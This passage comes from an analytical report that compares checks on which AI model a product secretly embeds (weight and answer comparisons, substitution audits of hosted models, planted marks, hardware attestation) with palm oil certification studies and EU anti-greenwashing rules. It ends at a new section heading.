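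Osprey Lab could answer some of these objections if it had kept a record of the random order of its model's training examples. Models memorize recent examples slightly better than early ones. Kuditipudi and colleagues check whether a suspect model shows the same pattern, because a separate model trained on the same data in a different order wouldn't show it. They tested more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open research models, and in all but six cases the probability of the pattern arising by chance was around one in a hundred million or less. A match would also suggest that Norwick's model derives from Osprey Lab's, and not the other way around, because the order was specific to Osprey Lab's training run. But outsiders rarely have such records, and the test works best with the probabilities behind each answer, which a chat window doesn't show.

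### Cisco and VAIL's study of NVIDIA's models

In *Models don't have passports*, Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) used both weights and behaviour to look for models derived from ones made in other countries. This is the Cisco research on country-of-origin labels that Townsend described. Cisco sells security products, and its partner VAIL developed one of the two methods, so both companies may gain if customers worry about models' hidden origins.

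The researchers studied Nemotron, a family of models from the American company NVIDIA. According to NVIDIA's own documents, some of these models started from Alibaba's Qwen, some from Meta's Llama and some from NVIDIA's own base models. For each Nemotron model, Cisco found the 15 models with the most similar weights in a catalog of 184, and VAIL found the 100 models with the most similar behaviour in a catalog of 1,159. The researchers then counted how many of these were Qwen models.

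| Documented base of the Nemotron models | Qwen share of neighbours by weights (Cisco) | Qwen share of neighbours by behaviour (VAIL) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% (22 models) | 28.1% (27 models) |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% (9 models) | 20.4% (10 models) |
| Llama | 0.0% (6 models) | 3.9% (9 models) |
| For comparison: Qwen's share of the whole catalog | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the order the documents suggest. When the researchers shuffled the group labels 100,000 times, at most one shuffle produced an ordering that strong. So signs of Qwen ancestry remain after NVIDIA trains a model further and releases it under an American name.

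The averages are much more convincing than the result for any single model. Under Cisco's method, Qwen models made up 7 to 33 percent of a model's neighbours, both for models based on Qwen and for those based on NVIDIA's own weights. An auditor who knew only that a third of a model's neighbours were Qwen couldn't tell which group it belonged to. Under VAIL's method, at least one Qwen-based model had no Qwen models among its 100 neighbours. The researchers call the results consistent with documented lineage but don't treat similarity as proof of descent.

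NVIDIA says it trained some models on text written by Qwen. That training, or differences between the two catalogs, could explain VAIL's higher figure for NVIDIA's own base models. VAIL's method needs the numerical scores behind a model's answers, so nobody could use it through ReplyDesk's chat window.

The study also didn't test whether any of the models were insecure or whether Alibaba could reach them.

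### Checking a rented model

Norwick could be honest and still be wrong about which model it runs. Large open models need expensive hardware. According to *Ventor-QTest* (2026), the official guide for one version of Kimi K2 calls for at least 16 graphics processors, so many companies rent the model from a host. The host could save money by quietly sending some requests to a cheaper model.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined unofficial resellers of access to well-known models. Of the 24 models tested from three services, 11 failed an identity check. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84 percent of questions correctly on a medical test through Google's own API, but only about 37 percent through the resellers. These services often have no named company behind them, so their failure rate is weak evidence about mainstream hosts. However, *One Token Is Enough*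 (2026) cites an earlier audit in which a third of the services offering Llama gave answers that differed from those of the published weights.

A deviation isn't necessarily fraud, because the host may have compressed the model to save memory, changed a setting or added its own instructions. *AgentProv* (2026) tested nine services and found signs of hidden instructions in five, which counted more tokens than the researchers had sent. A standard statistical test rejected all five, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it had detected a different model or only the extra instructions. ReplyDesk would present the same difficulty, since Norwick presumably gives its model instructions about hotels.

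Another audit, in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), raised an alarm 78 percent of the time when researchers replaced the model. It also raised an alarm 61 percent of the time when they kept the same model but changed how much it reasoned before answering, and 8 percent of the time when they slightly changed the randomness of its answers. An alarm therefore doesn't reliably show that the model was replaced.

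*API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) describes a test meant to allow for honest differences in how a service runs a model. The auditor runs her own copy of the advertised model and uses it to calculate how unlikely each of the service's answers is. She adjusts for differences that affect all the answers, such as a higher randomness setting, and counts the answers that are still very unlikely. If there are more than an honest service would normally produce, she concludes that another model wrote some of them.

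The company ran the test on 26 services it believed to be honest, and the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 percent for each. It then simulated services that sent one request in ten to a substitute model. With 200 requests, costing less than 16 cents in API fees, the test detected the substitution at least 69 percent of the time in 13 of 16 setups. In one setup, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, the test never detected it, even with 400 requests.

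All these tests assume that the service treats the auditor like any other customer. Cai, Shi and colleagues concluded in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that no software test available to outsiders could reliably catch a provider determined to deceive them. Some substitutions are hard to detect even without deliberate evasion. Programs that can distinguish different models by their writing with about 98 percent accuracy did no better than chance when the team tested them on a model and its compressed version.

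### Marks planted in advance

A developer can also prepare for such a dispute before releasing a model. Osprey Lab could train Osprey-32B to answer a secret phrase with a specific string of random characters, then later enter the phrase in ReplyDesk's chat window. If ReplyDesk gave the same reply, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation, and similar training data wouldn't explain it unless the secret had leaked.

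The method works only for marked models, and Kuditipudi and colleagues object that the developer has to alter a model to mark it. Norwick's further training might also erase the mark, so failing to find it wouldn't clear Norwick. Once Osprey Lab reveals the phrase to prove its case, others can look for the mark in their own copies and try to remove it.

A developer that wants credit, as Moonshot did, has a reason to plant marks in its models, but a developer whose name would put customers off has less reason to help a government find them. Planted marks are therefore probably more useful for enforcing licences than for enforcing warnings about Chinese models.

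### Hashes and attested hardware

If Norwick cooperates, an auditor can avoid most of this guesswork by checking the model file's hash and signature. But these checks don't show that Norwick uses the same file to answer hotel guests.

Hardware attestation can fill that gap. Some processors have a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that the server's operator can't secretly alter. When this area starts up, the chip calculates a hash of the software loaded into it, which can include the model, and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer has certified. A customer's computer can check the signature and the hash before it sends a question.

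Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slows a server, using a single NVIDIA H100 chip running a small Llama model. The protected server produced about 3 percent fewer tokens per second with 64 requests at once, and about 15 percent fewer with one request at a time. A busy service could probably accept the 3 percent loss, although the slowdown might be different for a model spread over 16 chips.

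Attestation shows which file is running, but not where the file came from. Norwick-Chat 2 has its own hash, which doesn't show that the model derives from Osprey-32B. But an auditor could compare the two models' weights once and publish the hash of the file she examined, and attestation would then show whether Norwick was still running that file. If Norwick switched models the day after her visit, the hash would change, whereas yearly audits alone couldn't catch the switch before the next visit.

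Norwick would have to use suitable hardware and software that outsiders can inspect, and everyone would have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Tern AI, which runs the small American model in ReplyDesk, would have to do the same. Attestation of one server also provides no evidence about a request that Norwick sends to another.

### Timber tests and satellite images

Some commodity claims can now be checked in similar ways. In 2021 a man went on trial for stealing maple trees from Olympic National Forest in Washington State. He had sold the wood to a mill, saying it came from private land. A government geneticist matched the wood's DNA to the remains of three trees in the forest, and the jury convicted the man. Like a comparison of model weights, the DNA test needed samples from both ends of the supply chain.

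Isotope tests on timber resemble tests that compare a product's answers with those of known AI models. The proportions of heavy and light oxygen and hydrogen in rainwater vary slightly from place to place, and trees take up this water as they grow. A laboratory can therefore compare a plank with reference samples from known forests. The comparison can often show that a claim about a region is false, but it may not distinguish two forests with similar climates. The result is weak if there are few reference samples from the region, just as a model provenance test is weak if its controls are poor.

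| AI test | Access needed | What a positive result can show | Similar commodity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of weights | Both models' weights | Shared trained weights, but not the direction of descent | Matching wood to a stump by DNA |
| Comparison of answers | Queries to the product, the possible base model and controls | Unusual similarity, with descent as one explanation | Isotope test |
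| Planted mark | The secret and queries to the product | Probable descent from the marked model | Synthetic DNA sprayed on cotton |
| Attested hash | Special hardware and the host's cooperation | Which file a server has loaded | Numbered seal on a container |

Such tests help less with palm oil. Refining removes most of the DNA, and a tank of oil from many mills has a blended isotope signature. Buyers can check the land instead. American Landsat satellites have photographed the world's forests for decades, and the European Sentinel-2 satellites now take more detailed pictures every few days. Anyone with a map of a plantation can see whether forest has disappeared there and roughly when. Old images could, for example, have dated the clearing at REA Kaltim, which auditors went years without recording as a failure.

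The European Union's deforestation law relies on satellite images. Importers supply the coordinates of the plots their goods came from, and officials can check those plots for clearing after the end of 2020. Clouds sometimes hide the ground, and software can misclassify mature plantations as forest. The images also don't show whether villagers consented to a plantation or which plantation's fruit went into a particular biscuit.

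Satellites are useful partly because they can photograph a farm without the grower's permission. Nobody can watch a company train a model that way. Anyone can keep a reference copy of Osprey-32B, but the auditor needs Norwick's permission to compare it with the weights on Norwick's servers.

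## What palm oil certification changed on plantations

Researchers can use satellite images to compare how fast certified and uncertified plantations lose forest. A difference between them may not be due to certification, because growers volunteer for it, and those who do may have had little forest left to clear or been more careful to begin with. Researchers therefore use similar plantations that were never certified to estimate how much forest the certified ones would have lost without certification.

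### 2,331 plantations in Indonesia

*Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (Carlson, Heilmayr and colleagues, 2017) mapped 2,331 plantations covering about 188,000 square kilometres. Of these, 163 supplied mills that were certified or had announced that they would seek certification. The RSPO provided many of the boundaries, and the team traced others from maps in audit reports.

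The team used Landsat images to track forest loss from 2001 to 2015. It counted land as forest if tree canopy covered more than 90 percent of it in 2000, excluding tree plantations, and recorded each year where the canopy had completely disappeared. It used data from another satellite instrument to locate fires, and separate maps to identify primary forest (mature natural forest) and peat, a waterlogged soil that stores a lot of carbon.

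Certified plantations were very different from the rest even before anyone certified them:

| | Certified | Uncertified |
|---|---|---|
| Plantation area | 17,212 km² | 170,355 km² |
| Forest in 2000 | 1,988 km² (12% of the area) | 61,383 km² (36%) |
| Land already under oil palm in 2000 | 40% | 6.5% |
| Share of the 2000 forest lost by 2015 | 84% | 38% |

To make a fair comparison, the team first dropped plantations with almost no forest or almost no unplanted land. It then used the characteristics of each remaining plantation to estimate its probability of becoming certified, called a propensity score. It matched certified plantations with uncertified ones that had similar scores and were in the same region, Sumatra or Kalimantan (Indonesian Borneo). The matched plantations also had similar deforestation rates up to 2008, the year before the first Indonesian certificate.

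Finally, the team checked whether clearing slowed more on the certified plantations than on their matches. They controlled for lasting differences between plantations, such as ownership, and for events that affected all of them in a given year, such as a drought. They treated plantations as certified from the date of the mill's letter announcing that it intended to seek certification, which came about ten months before the certificate on average.

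Certified plantations lost 6.6 percent of their forest each year after the letter. Without certification they would have lost an estimated 9.8 percent, so certification cut the rate by about a third. If certification had no effect, chance would produce a result this strong about 3 times in 100. The reduction was 40 percent in Kalimantan, but the team found no significant effect in Sumatra, where certified plantations had even less forest left.

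The result depends on what counts as forest. When the team lowered the canopy threshold from 90 percent to 60 or 30 percent, it no longer found a significant effect. That fits the RSPO's rules at the time, which protected primary forest and land with high conservation value but let growers clear much logged or degraded forest.

Carlson and colleagues found no effect on the clearing of forested peatland, although they had too few peat plantations to rule one out. Certified plantations had fewer fires, but that difference had appeared several years before certification, so the team didn't attribute it to certification.

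### A third of very little

The forest that certification saves in a year is roughly

forest still standing × reduction in the yearly rate of loss.

In 2015 the certified plantations had 330 square kilometres of forest left and had lost 91 since certification began, so they must have started with about 420, or 2.4 percent of their land. Cutting the annual rate of forest loss by 3.2 percentage points, from 9.8 to 6.6 percent, would save about 13 square kilometres a year, but only if every plantation joined on the same day. They joined gradually from 2009, and the team estimates that certification had saved 21 square kilometres in total by 2015.

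Plantations in Kalimantan and Sumatra lost almost 24,000 square kilometres of forest between 2000 and 2015, most of it before certification could have made a difference. But uncertified plantations still had about 38,000 square kilometres of forest in 2015, when the rate of loss across all plantations was 4 percent a year. At that rate, cutting the loss on uncertified land by a third would have saved about 500 square kilometres in one year, more than twenty times what certification had saved altogether. Whether certification would work as well there is unknown, because those growers hadn't volunteered for it and many would have had to give up much more.

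Growers had several reasons to certify plantations with little forest. The RSPO requires a working mill, and a company builds one only after planting enough land to supply it. Companies also tended to start with their oldest plantations. Certified plantations dated from 1993 on average, and by March 2017 no plantation begun after 2008 had a certificate. A company certifying newer land might have to pay compensation for past clearing and pay for a more difficult audit. Indonesian rules also required companies to use all the arable land they leased, including forest. Heilmayr told UC Santa Barbara that the next step was to encourage companies to conserve forests instead of merely avoiding deforestation.

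### Clearing first and certifying later

The 84 percent loss on certified plantations raises doubts about the sustainability label. In *Sustainable palm oil may not be so sustainable*, Cazzolla Gatti, Liang and colleagues (2019) used similar evidence to argue that certified oil often comes from land that recently lost its forest. According to Mongabay (2020), they found that tree loss from 2001 to 2016 equalled 38.3 percent of the area of certified plantations in Indonesia, against 34.2 percent for all oil palm concessions (land that companies have permission to develop). In a follow-up study, Cazzolla Gatti reported that 85 percent of the certified supply areas in Borneo had been forests with orangutans in 1999.

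Cazzolla Gatti called RSPO certification "meaningless" and "greenwashing" in Free Malaysia Today's *No such thing as sustainable palm oil, says biologist* (2020). Certifiers called the follow-up study biased.

The two research teams largely agree about the history. According to Carlson and colleagues, about 97 percent of the deforestation on certified plantations happened before the mills announced they would seek certification. Cazzolla Gatti's percentages combine clearing before and after certification and aren't based on comparisons between plantations of similar age and forest cover, so they can't show whether certification changed anything. Satellite figures for tree loss can also include old palms or rubber trees that growers cut down to replant, which would make older plantations look worse unless researchers exclude those trees.

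Matching can hide some of the clearing that certification causes. A grower that plans to certify may rush to clear land before the restrictions begin. The main model would not count that clearing as an effect of certification, because it matched on deforestation up to 2008 and so treated the early clearing as an existing difference between growers.

Carlson and colleagues tested for such a rush by matching plantations only on the years up to 2003, before the RSPO existed. The certified plantations cleared forest 36 percent faster than their matches four to eight years before certification. After certification, they cleared it 20 percent more slowly, but this reduction was no longer statistically significant. The satellite data don't show whether growers were clearing ahead of the rules or simply finishing their plantations so that a mill could open.

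The evidence that certification slows later clearing is good but not conclusive, and Cazzolla Gatti is right that the label does not rule out earlier clearing. The RSPO's ban on clearing primary forest applies from November 2005. A grower who cleared such a forest in 2004 could still sell certified oil, so a shopper who took the label to mean that the plantation had not recently been forest would be wrong.

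### Effects outside the fence

A certified company could protect the forest on one plantation and clear more on another. Its mill could also change what neighbouring farmers do. These effects, which economists call spillovers, can cancel out the direct benefit of certification or add to it.

Heilmayr, Carlson and Benedict (2020), in *Deforestation spillovers from oil palm sustainability certification*, looked for such spillovers in Kalimantan. They laid a grid of points two kilometres apart over land within 82 kilometres of a palm oil mill, about the greatest distance from which a mill normally buys fruit. For each forested point, they recorded whether anyone cleared it between 2004 and 2016. They tested whether clearing was related to the certified share of nearby milling capacity, or to the share of the landowner's other plantations that were certified.

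The answer depended on the government's zoning. Indonesia reserves some land as "forest estate", where growing oil palm is largely illegal, and zones other land for farming and other uses, although some of that land has forest on it too. The researchers used their model to simulate Kalimantan with and without certification:

| Land | Change in forest by 2016 due to certification, middle estimate | Range of 95% of simulations |
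|---|---|---|
| Certified plantations | +28 km² | +19 to +37 |
| Other land in the forest estate | +49 km² | +7 to +141 |
| Other land zoned for farming and other uses | −46 km² | −72 to −18 |
| All land outside certified plantations | +7 km² | −51 to +97 |

Certification apparently moved some clearing from land where it was illegal to land where it was legal. Heilmayr and colleagues think that certified mills asked outside suppliers to prove that their fruit was legal, so small farmers planted where they could get the papers. The researchers inferred this from the pattern of clearing because they couldn't see who had cleared each site. Companies with more certified plantations also cleared less of the forest estate on their uncertified ones, and the researchers found no sign that companies had shifted deforestation to those plantations overall.

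The middle estimate was that certification saved 52 square kilometres of forest, counting both direct and indirect effects. About a fifth of the simulations showed no net gain. Even the highest estimate is less than 2 percent of the 14,432 square kilometres of forest that Kalimantan's oil palm concessions lost after the first RSPO certificate in 2009.

The study also gives some support to the earlier result. If certification had pushed clearing onto uncertified plantations, comparing certified plantations with them would have overstated certification's effect. But allowing for spillovers barely changed the estimated effect inside certified plantations.

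### Orangutans and villages

The RSPO also promises benefits for wildlife, workers and neighbours. Morgans, Meijaard and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the effectiveness of palm oil certification in delivering multiple sustainability objectives*, compared 91 certified concessions in Kalimantan with similar uncertified ones on six measures. The environmental and social results were:

| Average per concession or its neighbouring villages | Certified, before and after | Uncertified, before and after |
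|---|---|---|
| Orangutans | 18 → 12.3 | 22.6 → 18.1 |
| Fires | 2 → 6.7 | 2 → 6.4 |
| Households with official letters confirming poverty | 13.3 → 48.1 | 17.5 → 68.8 |
| Rural health facilities, relative to population | 1.14 → 0.90 | 1.41 → 0.81 |

None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant. The remaining two measures, fruit yields and share prices, rose more for certified companies, but those differences weren't significant either. The share prices came from only 14 listed companies, nine of them with certified land. Morgans and colleagues still write that certification brought better economic results, which is more than their tests support.

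The failure to find a benefit for orangutans is also weaker evidence than it looks. The figures compared are from 1999 and 2014, but certification in Indonesia began in 2009, so many of the orangutans may have disappeared in the ten years before any plantation had a certificate. Similarly, poverty letters help families get hospital care and scholarships, so the increase in letters may mean that more families knew to ask for one.

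Village censuses cover the social effects more fully. *Impact of palm oil sustainability certification on village well-being and poverty* (Santika, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) combined 18 indicators, such as electricity, schools, conflicts and water pollution, for villages in Sumatra and Kalimantan. It compared 500 villages where plantations had received certificates 5 to 11 years earlier with villages that had a similar amount of uncertified oil palm.

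In villages where most people had already been living from cash crops or other work for the market, certification was associated with a 4 percent improvement in well-being relative to the comparison villages. Where most people had lived by growing their own food, fishing and gathering from the forest, it was associated with an 11 percent decline. The decline came mainly from more conflict, more low-paid farm labour, and more water and air pollution.

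Santika and colleagues don't blame certification for that decline, which may instead come from plantation size. The typical certified plantation covered about 8,000 hectares, compared with 2,500 for the typical uncertified industrial one, and a very large plantation may overwhelm people who depend on the surrounding forest and rivers. The team matched villages on the area under oil palm inside each village, but not on the size of the company's whole operation. If size is the cause, the link between certification and the decline is another effect of which companies volunteer, because large companies can most easily afford certification. Even so, certification didn't protect these villages from the harm.

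The census also shows that, compared with similar villages without industrial oil palm, villages that had depended on the market lost 9 percent in well-being after plantations arrived, and subsistence villages lost 16 percent. A village could therefore be better off with a certified plantation than with an uncertified one, but still worse off than with no plantation.

Neither study measured what individual smallholders earned. The yield and share price data are for companies, which manage about 90 percent of certified land, and village averages can conceal that some farmers gained while others lost. Qaim and Sibhatu found that the costs of certification sometimes cancel out its higher prices, so certified smallholders may not be richer.

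### The stricter standard of 2018

Defenders of the RSPO usually cite the one-third reduction first. A reply quoted in ABC News' *'Sustainable palm oil' may not be so sustainable after all* cited it, along with research that found 66 to 75 percent fewer fire hotspots on certified plantations. The reply's writer conceded that orangutan numbers fell by about 2.2 percent a year with or without certification. The fire figures are less impressive because certified plantations already had fewer fires before certification.

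Defenders can also point out that the standard has changed. Mongabay's *RSPO fails to deliver on environmental and social sustainability study finds* (2018) reported a campaign group's complaint that growers could still drain peat and clear secondary forest, which is forest that has regrown after clearing or logging. Late that year the RSPO added protection for forests that store a lot of carbon. It also committed to avoiding peatland and made it mandatory for mills to buy only legal fruit from outside growers.

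Stricter RSPO rules could protect more forest on each certified plantation but less forest overall. Carlson told Mongabay (*Study RSPO certification prunes deforestation in Indonesia but not by much*, 2017) that stricter rules would probably exclude growers who couldn't afford to comply, leaving them with even less reason to protect their forest.

The forest studies by Carlson's and Heilmayr's teams used data that ended in 2015 and 2016, so they do not cover the new standard. Its effect will be hard to test because by 2018 Indonesian growers had almost stopped clearing forest for industrial oil palm, whether or not they had promised to stop.

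Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector achieve high compliance*, which studies a different kind of promise, the pledge by many palm oil companies not to produce or buy oil from newly deforested land. The team linked plantations to mills and mills to their owners, then compared forest loss before the pledges with loss from 2018 to 2020, when companies were fully carrying them out.

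| Concessions linked to mill owners | Forest loss per year, 2001–2012 | Forest loss per year, 2018–2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a pledge (328) | 7.10% | 0.48% | −6.6 points |
| Without a pledge (164) | 7.12% | 0.62% | −6.5 points |

Companies with pledges could truthfully report that deforestation in their supply chains had fallen by more than 90 percent, but it fell almost as much elsewhere. The difference attributed to the pledges was only 0.12 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from chance. The team calls this high compliance without "additionality", meaning that companies kept their promises but didn't demonstrably save any extra forest.

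By 2012 only about a tenth of the land in either group was still forested. Palm oil prices were also lower in 2018 to 2020 than in the earlier period, and the government had restricted new plantations and peat clearing. Any of these could have stopped growers from clearing forest, although researchers have questioned whether the government's restrictions worked.

The pledges may still have had an effect that this comparison can't detect. A grower whose current buyer has no pledge might avoid clearing land to keep from losing future buyers that have one. The pledges would then improve both groups. Stigler and colleagues also suggest that the pledges could start to matter if prices rise and clearing becomes tempting again.

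### Timber, coffee and soy

Palm oil doesn't seem to be an unusually bad case. Carlson and colleagues estimate that certification reduced deforestation on palm oil plantations by 33 percent. That is high compared with the other studies they list, in which certification of logging, timber plantations or coffee reduced deforestation by 2 to 25 percent, or which found no effect.

*Social and Environmental Impacts of Forest Management Certification in Indonesia* (Miteva, Loucks and Pattanayak, 2015) compared logging concessions in the same part of Borneo, some certified by the Forest Stewardship Council and some not. Certification reduced deforestation by 5 percentage points between 2000 and 2008 and made air pollution less common. It didn't significantly affect fires, and it increased the number of gaps inside the forest. One of the researchers worked for the World Wildlife Fund, part of the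 environmental network that helped found the RSPO.

McGill University's *Palm oil plantations and deforestation in Guatemala* was less favourable, finding no evidence that certification protects effectively against deforestation. Certified plantations and mills contributed to forest loss even in protected regions. This weakens the label's claim more than it weakens the estimates from Indonesia, because a certified plantation can clear forest and still clear less than it would have without certification.

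Under Brazil's Soy Moratorium, major traders agreed not to buy soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon. This did save additional forest, according to Stigler and colleagues. Some of the clearing may have moved elsewhere. The moratorium put pressure on farmers who wanted to clear land, whereas the RSPO mostly certified growers who had finished clearing theirs.

### What this means for naming AI models

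If governments keep disclosure of embedded models voluntary, the first companies to name their models will probably be those with little to hide or change. A company that uses only well-known American models can easily post a notice. DoorDash, which uses 25 Chinese model families, would have more to explain.

An invented example shows how that could mislead people in two ways. Suppose 100 companies each send a million requests a day to AI models. Ten of them send 2 percent of their requests to Chinese models and volunteer to post a notice. The other 90 send 40 percent and post nothing. If the notice leads the volunteers to cut their use of Chinese models by a third, total requests to Chinese models fall from 36.2 million a day to about 36.1 million, or by 0.2 percent. But anyone who compared the two groups would find that companies with a notice used Chinese models about one-thirtieth as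 much as the others, and might credit the notice with a difference that mostly existed before it.

A mandatory rule would reach the other 90, though companies could still act before it took effect. Early clearing on plantations would have been a harm that certification caused, but the officials behind the proposed US website notice want companies to switch AI models early. An evaluation that started when the rule took effect would miss any early switches, so the measurements should start before the rule is announced. Reuters has already reported the plan, and some companies may have started switching.

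Spillovers are likely too. A hotel chain could shut down its own copy of a Chinese model and buy ReplyDesk from Norwick. If the rule covered only models a company runs itself, the chain would have nothing to disclose, even though its guests would still be talking to a model derived from Osprey-32B. Companies might also leave Chinese models simply because American open-weight models had improved. Companies covered by the rule would then seem to be responding to it, as with the palm oil pledges, unless somebody also tracked companies it didn't cover.

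Officials need to decide what a disclosure label is for before anyone can measure its effects. Morgans and colleagues criticized the RSPO for goals such as to "maintain and enhance" protected species, and asked for specific targets measured against each plantation's starting condition. Disclosure rules need the same precision. If the aim is to reduce dependence on Chinese models, the natural measure is the share of requests those models handle, or the time a company would need to replace them. If the aim is security, the measure might be how quickly a hospital can find every product that contains a flawed model. If the aim is to inform customers, researchers could ask customers which model they are using.

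Researchers could evaluate palm oil certification years later because satellites had been photographing the forests since before the RSPO existed, and because the RSPO published the boundaries of certified plantations. No comparable archive shows which models products used last year. The House committees got some figures from Airbnb and DoorDash by asking for them. To learn whether a disclosure rule works, officials would need to collect similar figures from many more companies, including some the rule will not cover, before the rule takes effect.

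## Misleading labels and the rules against them

Certification may have saved some forest, but its labels can still mislead shoppers. Greenwashing means making a product or company appear better for the environment than the evidence supports. A company can do this by making a claim that is false, too vague to test, or true of only one part of a product but worded so that people apply it to the whole. It can also print a seal that nobody independent has checked. Sellers of AI products can mislead customers in all of these ways, but Europe's newest rules cover only environmental and social claims.

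### From organic grain to chocolate spread

Between 2010 and 2017, an American farmer, Randy Constant, sold ordinary grain as certified organic. He had certified organic fields in Missouri and Nebraska, but most of the grain came from other land or from fields where he had used forbidden chemicals. Prosecutors counted more than $142 million in sales, most of them fraudulent, and in 2019 a federal judge in Iowa sentenced him to just over ten years in prison. He might have been caught sooner if someone had compared his sales with what the certified fields could yield, much as RSPO compares tonnes bought and sold.

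A regulator has less to check when a claim is vague. In 2009 the Advertising Standards Authority, which polices British advertising, ruled against a Malaysian Palm Oil Council magazine advertisement headlined "Palm Oil: The Green Answer", a claim that no measurement could confirm or refute.

A vague claim can mislead even if it carries a seal. The German sweet maker Katjes advertised its production as "climate neutral" and printed a logo that referred readers to the website of ClimatePartner, a company that helps businesses offset their emissions. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in June 2024 that the advertisement was misleading. "Climate neutral" could mean that Katjes had cut its emissions or that it had paid for reductions elsewhere, and the court held that the advertisement itself had to explain which, rather than leave the explanation to a website.

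The Belgian supermarket chain Delhaize truthfully told customers that its own chocolate spread contained no palm oil, and used this to advertise the spread as better for the planet and for their health. Ferrero, which makes Nutella with certified palm oil, sued, and in 2017 a Brussels appeal court ordered Delhaize to stop. Oil palms yield several times as much oil per hectare as sunflowers or rapeseed, so a spread without palm oil may well need more land.

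Tested Green, an American business, sold environmental certificates for $189.95 to $549.95. According to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acted against it in 2011, Tested Green never tested any of the more than 100 companies that bought its seal. Two trade associations had endorsed the scheme, but Tested Green's owner controlled both. RSPO's mark is far better because an outside auditor visits the plantation, although some auditors have missed serious violations.

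### The Commission's surveys

Officials and campaigners usually cite the European Commission's figures when arguing for new rules. *New EU Anti-Greenwashing Rules Enter into Force* (Segal, 2026) repeats the best known, that more than half of companies' green claims in the EU were vague or misleading and 40 percent had no supporting evidence. Those shares come from a 2020 study in which assessors examined 150 claims and judged 53 percent vague, misleading or unfounded. Even if the 150 had been a random sample of all green claims, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way.

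The Commission and national consumer authorities also searched company websites that year and selected 344 green claims that looked doubtful. They concluded that 42 percent of these were probably false or deceptive enough to be illegal. That figure applies only to the doubtful claims, not to green claims in general. In half of the cases they had trouble telling whether the claim covered the whole product or only a component, which suggests that Delhaize's mistake is common.

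Statistics about labels need similar care. EEB's *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, a press release from a federation of environmental groups, reports 230 ecolabels in the EU, almost half of them with very weak verification or none. These figures count each label once, however many products carry it. EEB also writes that three out of four products on the EU market carry a green claim, but the study it links to covered only non-food products.

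None of these surveys measured whether shoppers believed the claims or bought anything because of them. The assessors also did not test the products. A claim without evidence may still be true, and some of the 40 percent probably were.

### What sellers in the EU may no longer claim

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), on empowering consumers for the green transition, has applied since 27 September 2026. It adds several environmental claims to the EU's list of sales practices that are illegal in all circumstances. An authority only has to show that a seller used a listed practice, whereas for most other misleading claims it also has to show that the claim would probably affect an average consumer's decision.

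| What is wrong with the claim | Rule for sellers |
|---|---|
| It is false | Already illegal as a misleading practice |
| It is too vague to test | No general claims such as "eco-friendly" without proof of recognized excellent environmental performance |
| It is true of only one part | No environmental claim about a whole product or business if it concerns only one aspect |
| Nobody independent checked the seal | No sustainability label unless a public authority established it or a qualifying certification scheme supports it |

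Sellers can also no longer call a product climate neutral on the basis of offsets they paid for. *Brussels has a one-legged plan to fight greenwashing* (Gros, 2026) gives the example of an airline advertising a carbon-neutral flight. A specific claim, such as "made with 100 percent renewable energy", remains legal if it is true. The US FTC's guidelines already presume that general environmental claims are misleading, according to the legal news site JD Supra, but the EU goes somewhat further by prohibiting such claims when they are unsupported.

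To qualify, a certification scheme has to publish its requirements, develop them with experts and other interested groups, and admit every trader on fair terms. It must suspend or withdraw the label when a trader breaks the rules. Whoever checks compliance has to be competent and independent of both the trader and the owner of the scheme. Tested Green would clearly fail. RSPO's arrangements seem designed to pass, since separate firms do the audits and another organization accredits those firms. But the directive doesn't stop a grower from choosing and paying its auditor, so a legal label can still have the weakness that the Gujarat trial exposed.

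Each member state has to write the directive into its own law, and many were late. Mondaq's *EU Commission pushes for transposition of the EmpCo Directive on environmental claims* lists 20 states, including France, Spain and the Netherlands, that received formal notices in May for not finishing. Until a country finishes, its authorities generally can't enforce the new bans against a company, although they can still use the older law on misleading practices. Austria was on the list but has since changed its law, according to the Austrian chamber of commerce (WKÖ, 2026).

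Early enforcement has mostly been preparation. The German campaign group Deutsche Umwelthilfe says in *DUH begrüßt neue EU-Richtlinie EmpCo gegen Greenwashing* that it will continue its spot checks of companies and products and take violators to court. France's consumer authority already treated the misuse of labels as a misleading practice. One of its officials told CosmeticOBS, a cosmetics industry publication, about companies that used a label after leaving the scheme, or made environmental claims for a label that guarantees only that a product contains no substances harmful to health.

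### The end of the Green Claims Directive

A company now risks a penalty for an unsupported claim, but the EU has no common procedure for approving claims. The Green Claims Directive, which the Commission proposed in March 2023, would have created one. According to WKÖ, an accredited independent body would have had to check environmental claims before companies published them, and some claims would have needed an analysis of the product's whole life cycle.

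Negotiations between the Parliament and the member states were well advanced when the Commission announced, on 20 June 2025, that it intended to withdraw its proposal on green claims. According to the European Parliament's *Substantiating and communicating green claims*, the negotiators cancelled the meeting planned for three days later. Just Drinks' *EU green claims on halt as Commission withdraws proposal* reports that the Commission objected to the burden on about 30 million businesses with very few employees, which make up 96 percent of EU companies. The Commission said it would drop the proposal if it still covered those businesses.

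The proposal then stayed on the Commission's list of pending laws for more than a year. The European Commission's *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), published on 4 November, proposes withdrawing initiatives that lack enough support in the Parliament and among member states. WKÖ welcomed the withdrawal of the Green Claims Directive as part of that programme. The withdrawal could still be legally disputed. Euronews (2025) cited a 2015 court ruling that the Commission may withdraw a proposal only for good reason, such as deadlock, and doubted that this one qualified. The Commission can now argue deadlock more easily, although its own announcement helped to cause the deadlock.

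WKÖ, a business lobby, thinks companies would have responded to the directive by dropping their environmental claims or withdrawing products from sale. This prediction is self-interested but plausible, because companies can avoid the cost of having a claim checked in advance by not making it.

### Presto's "own" voice

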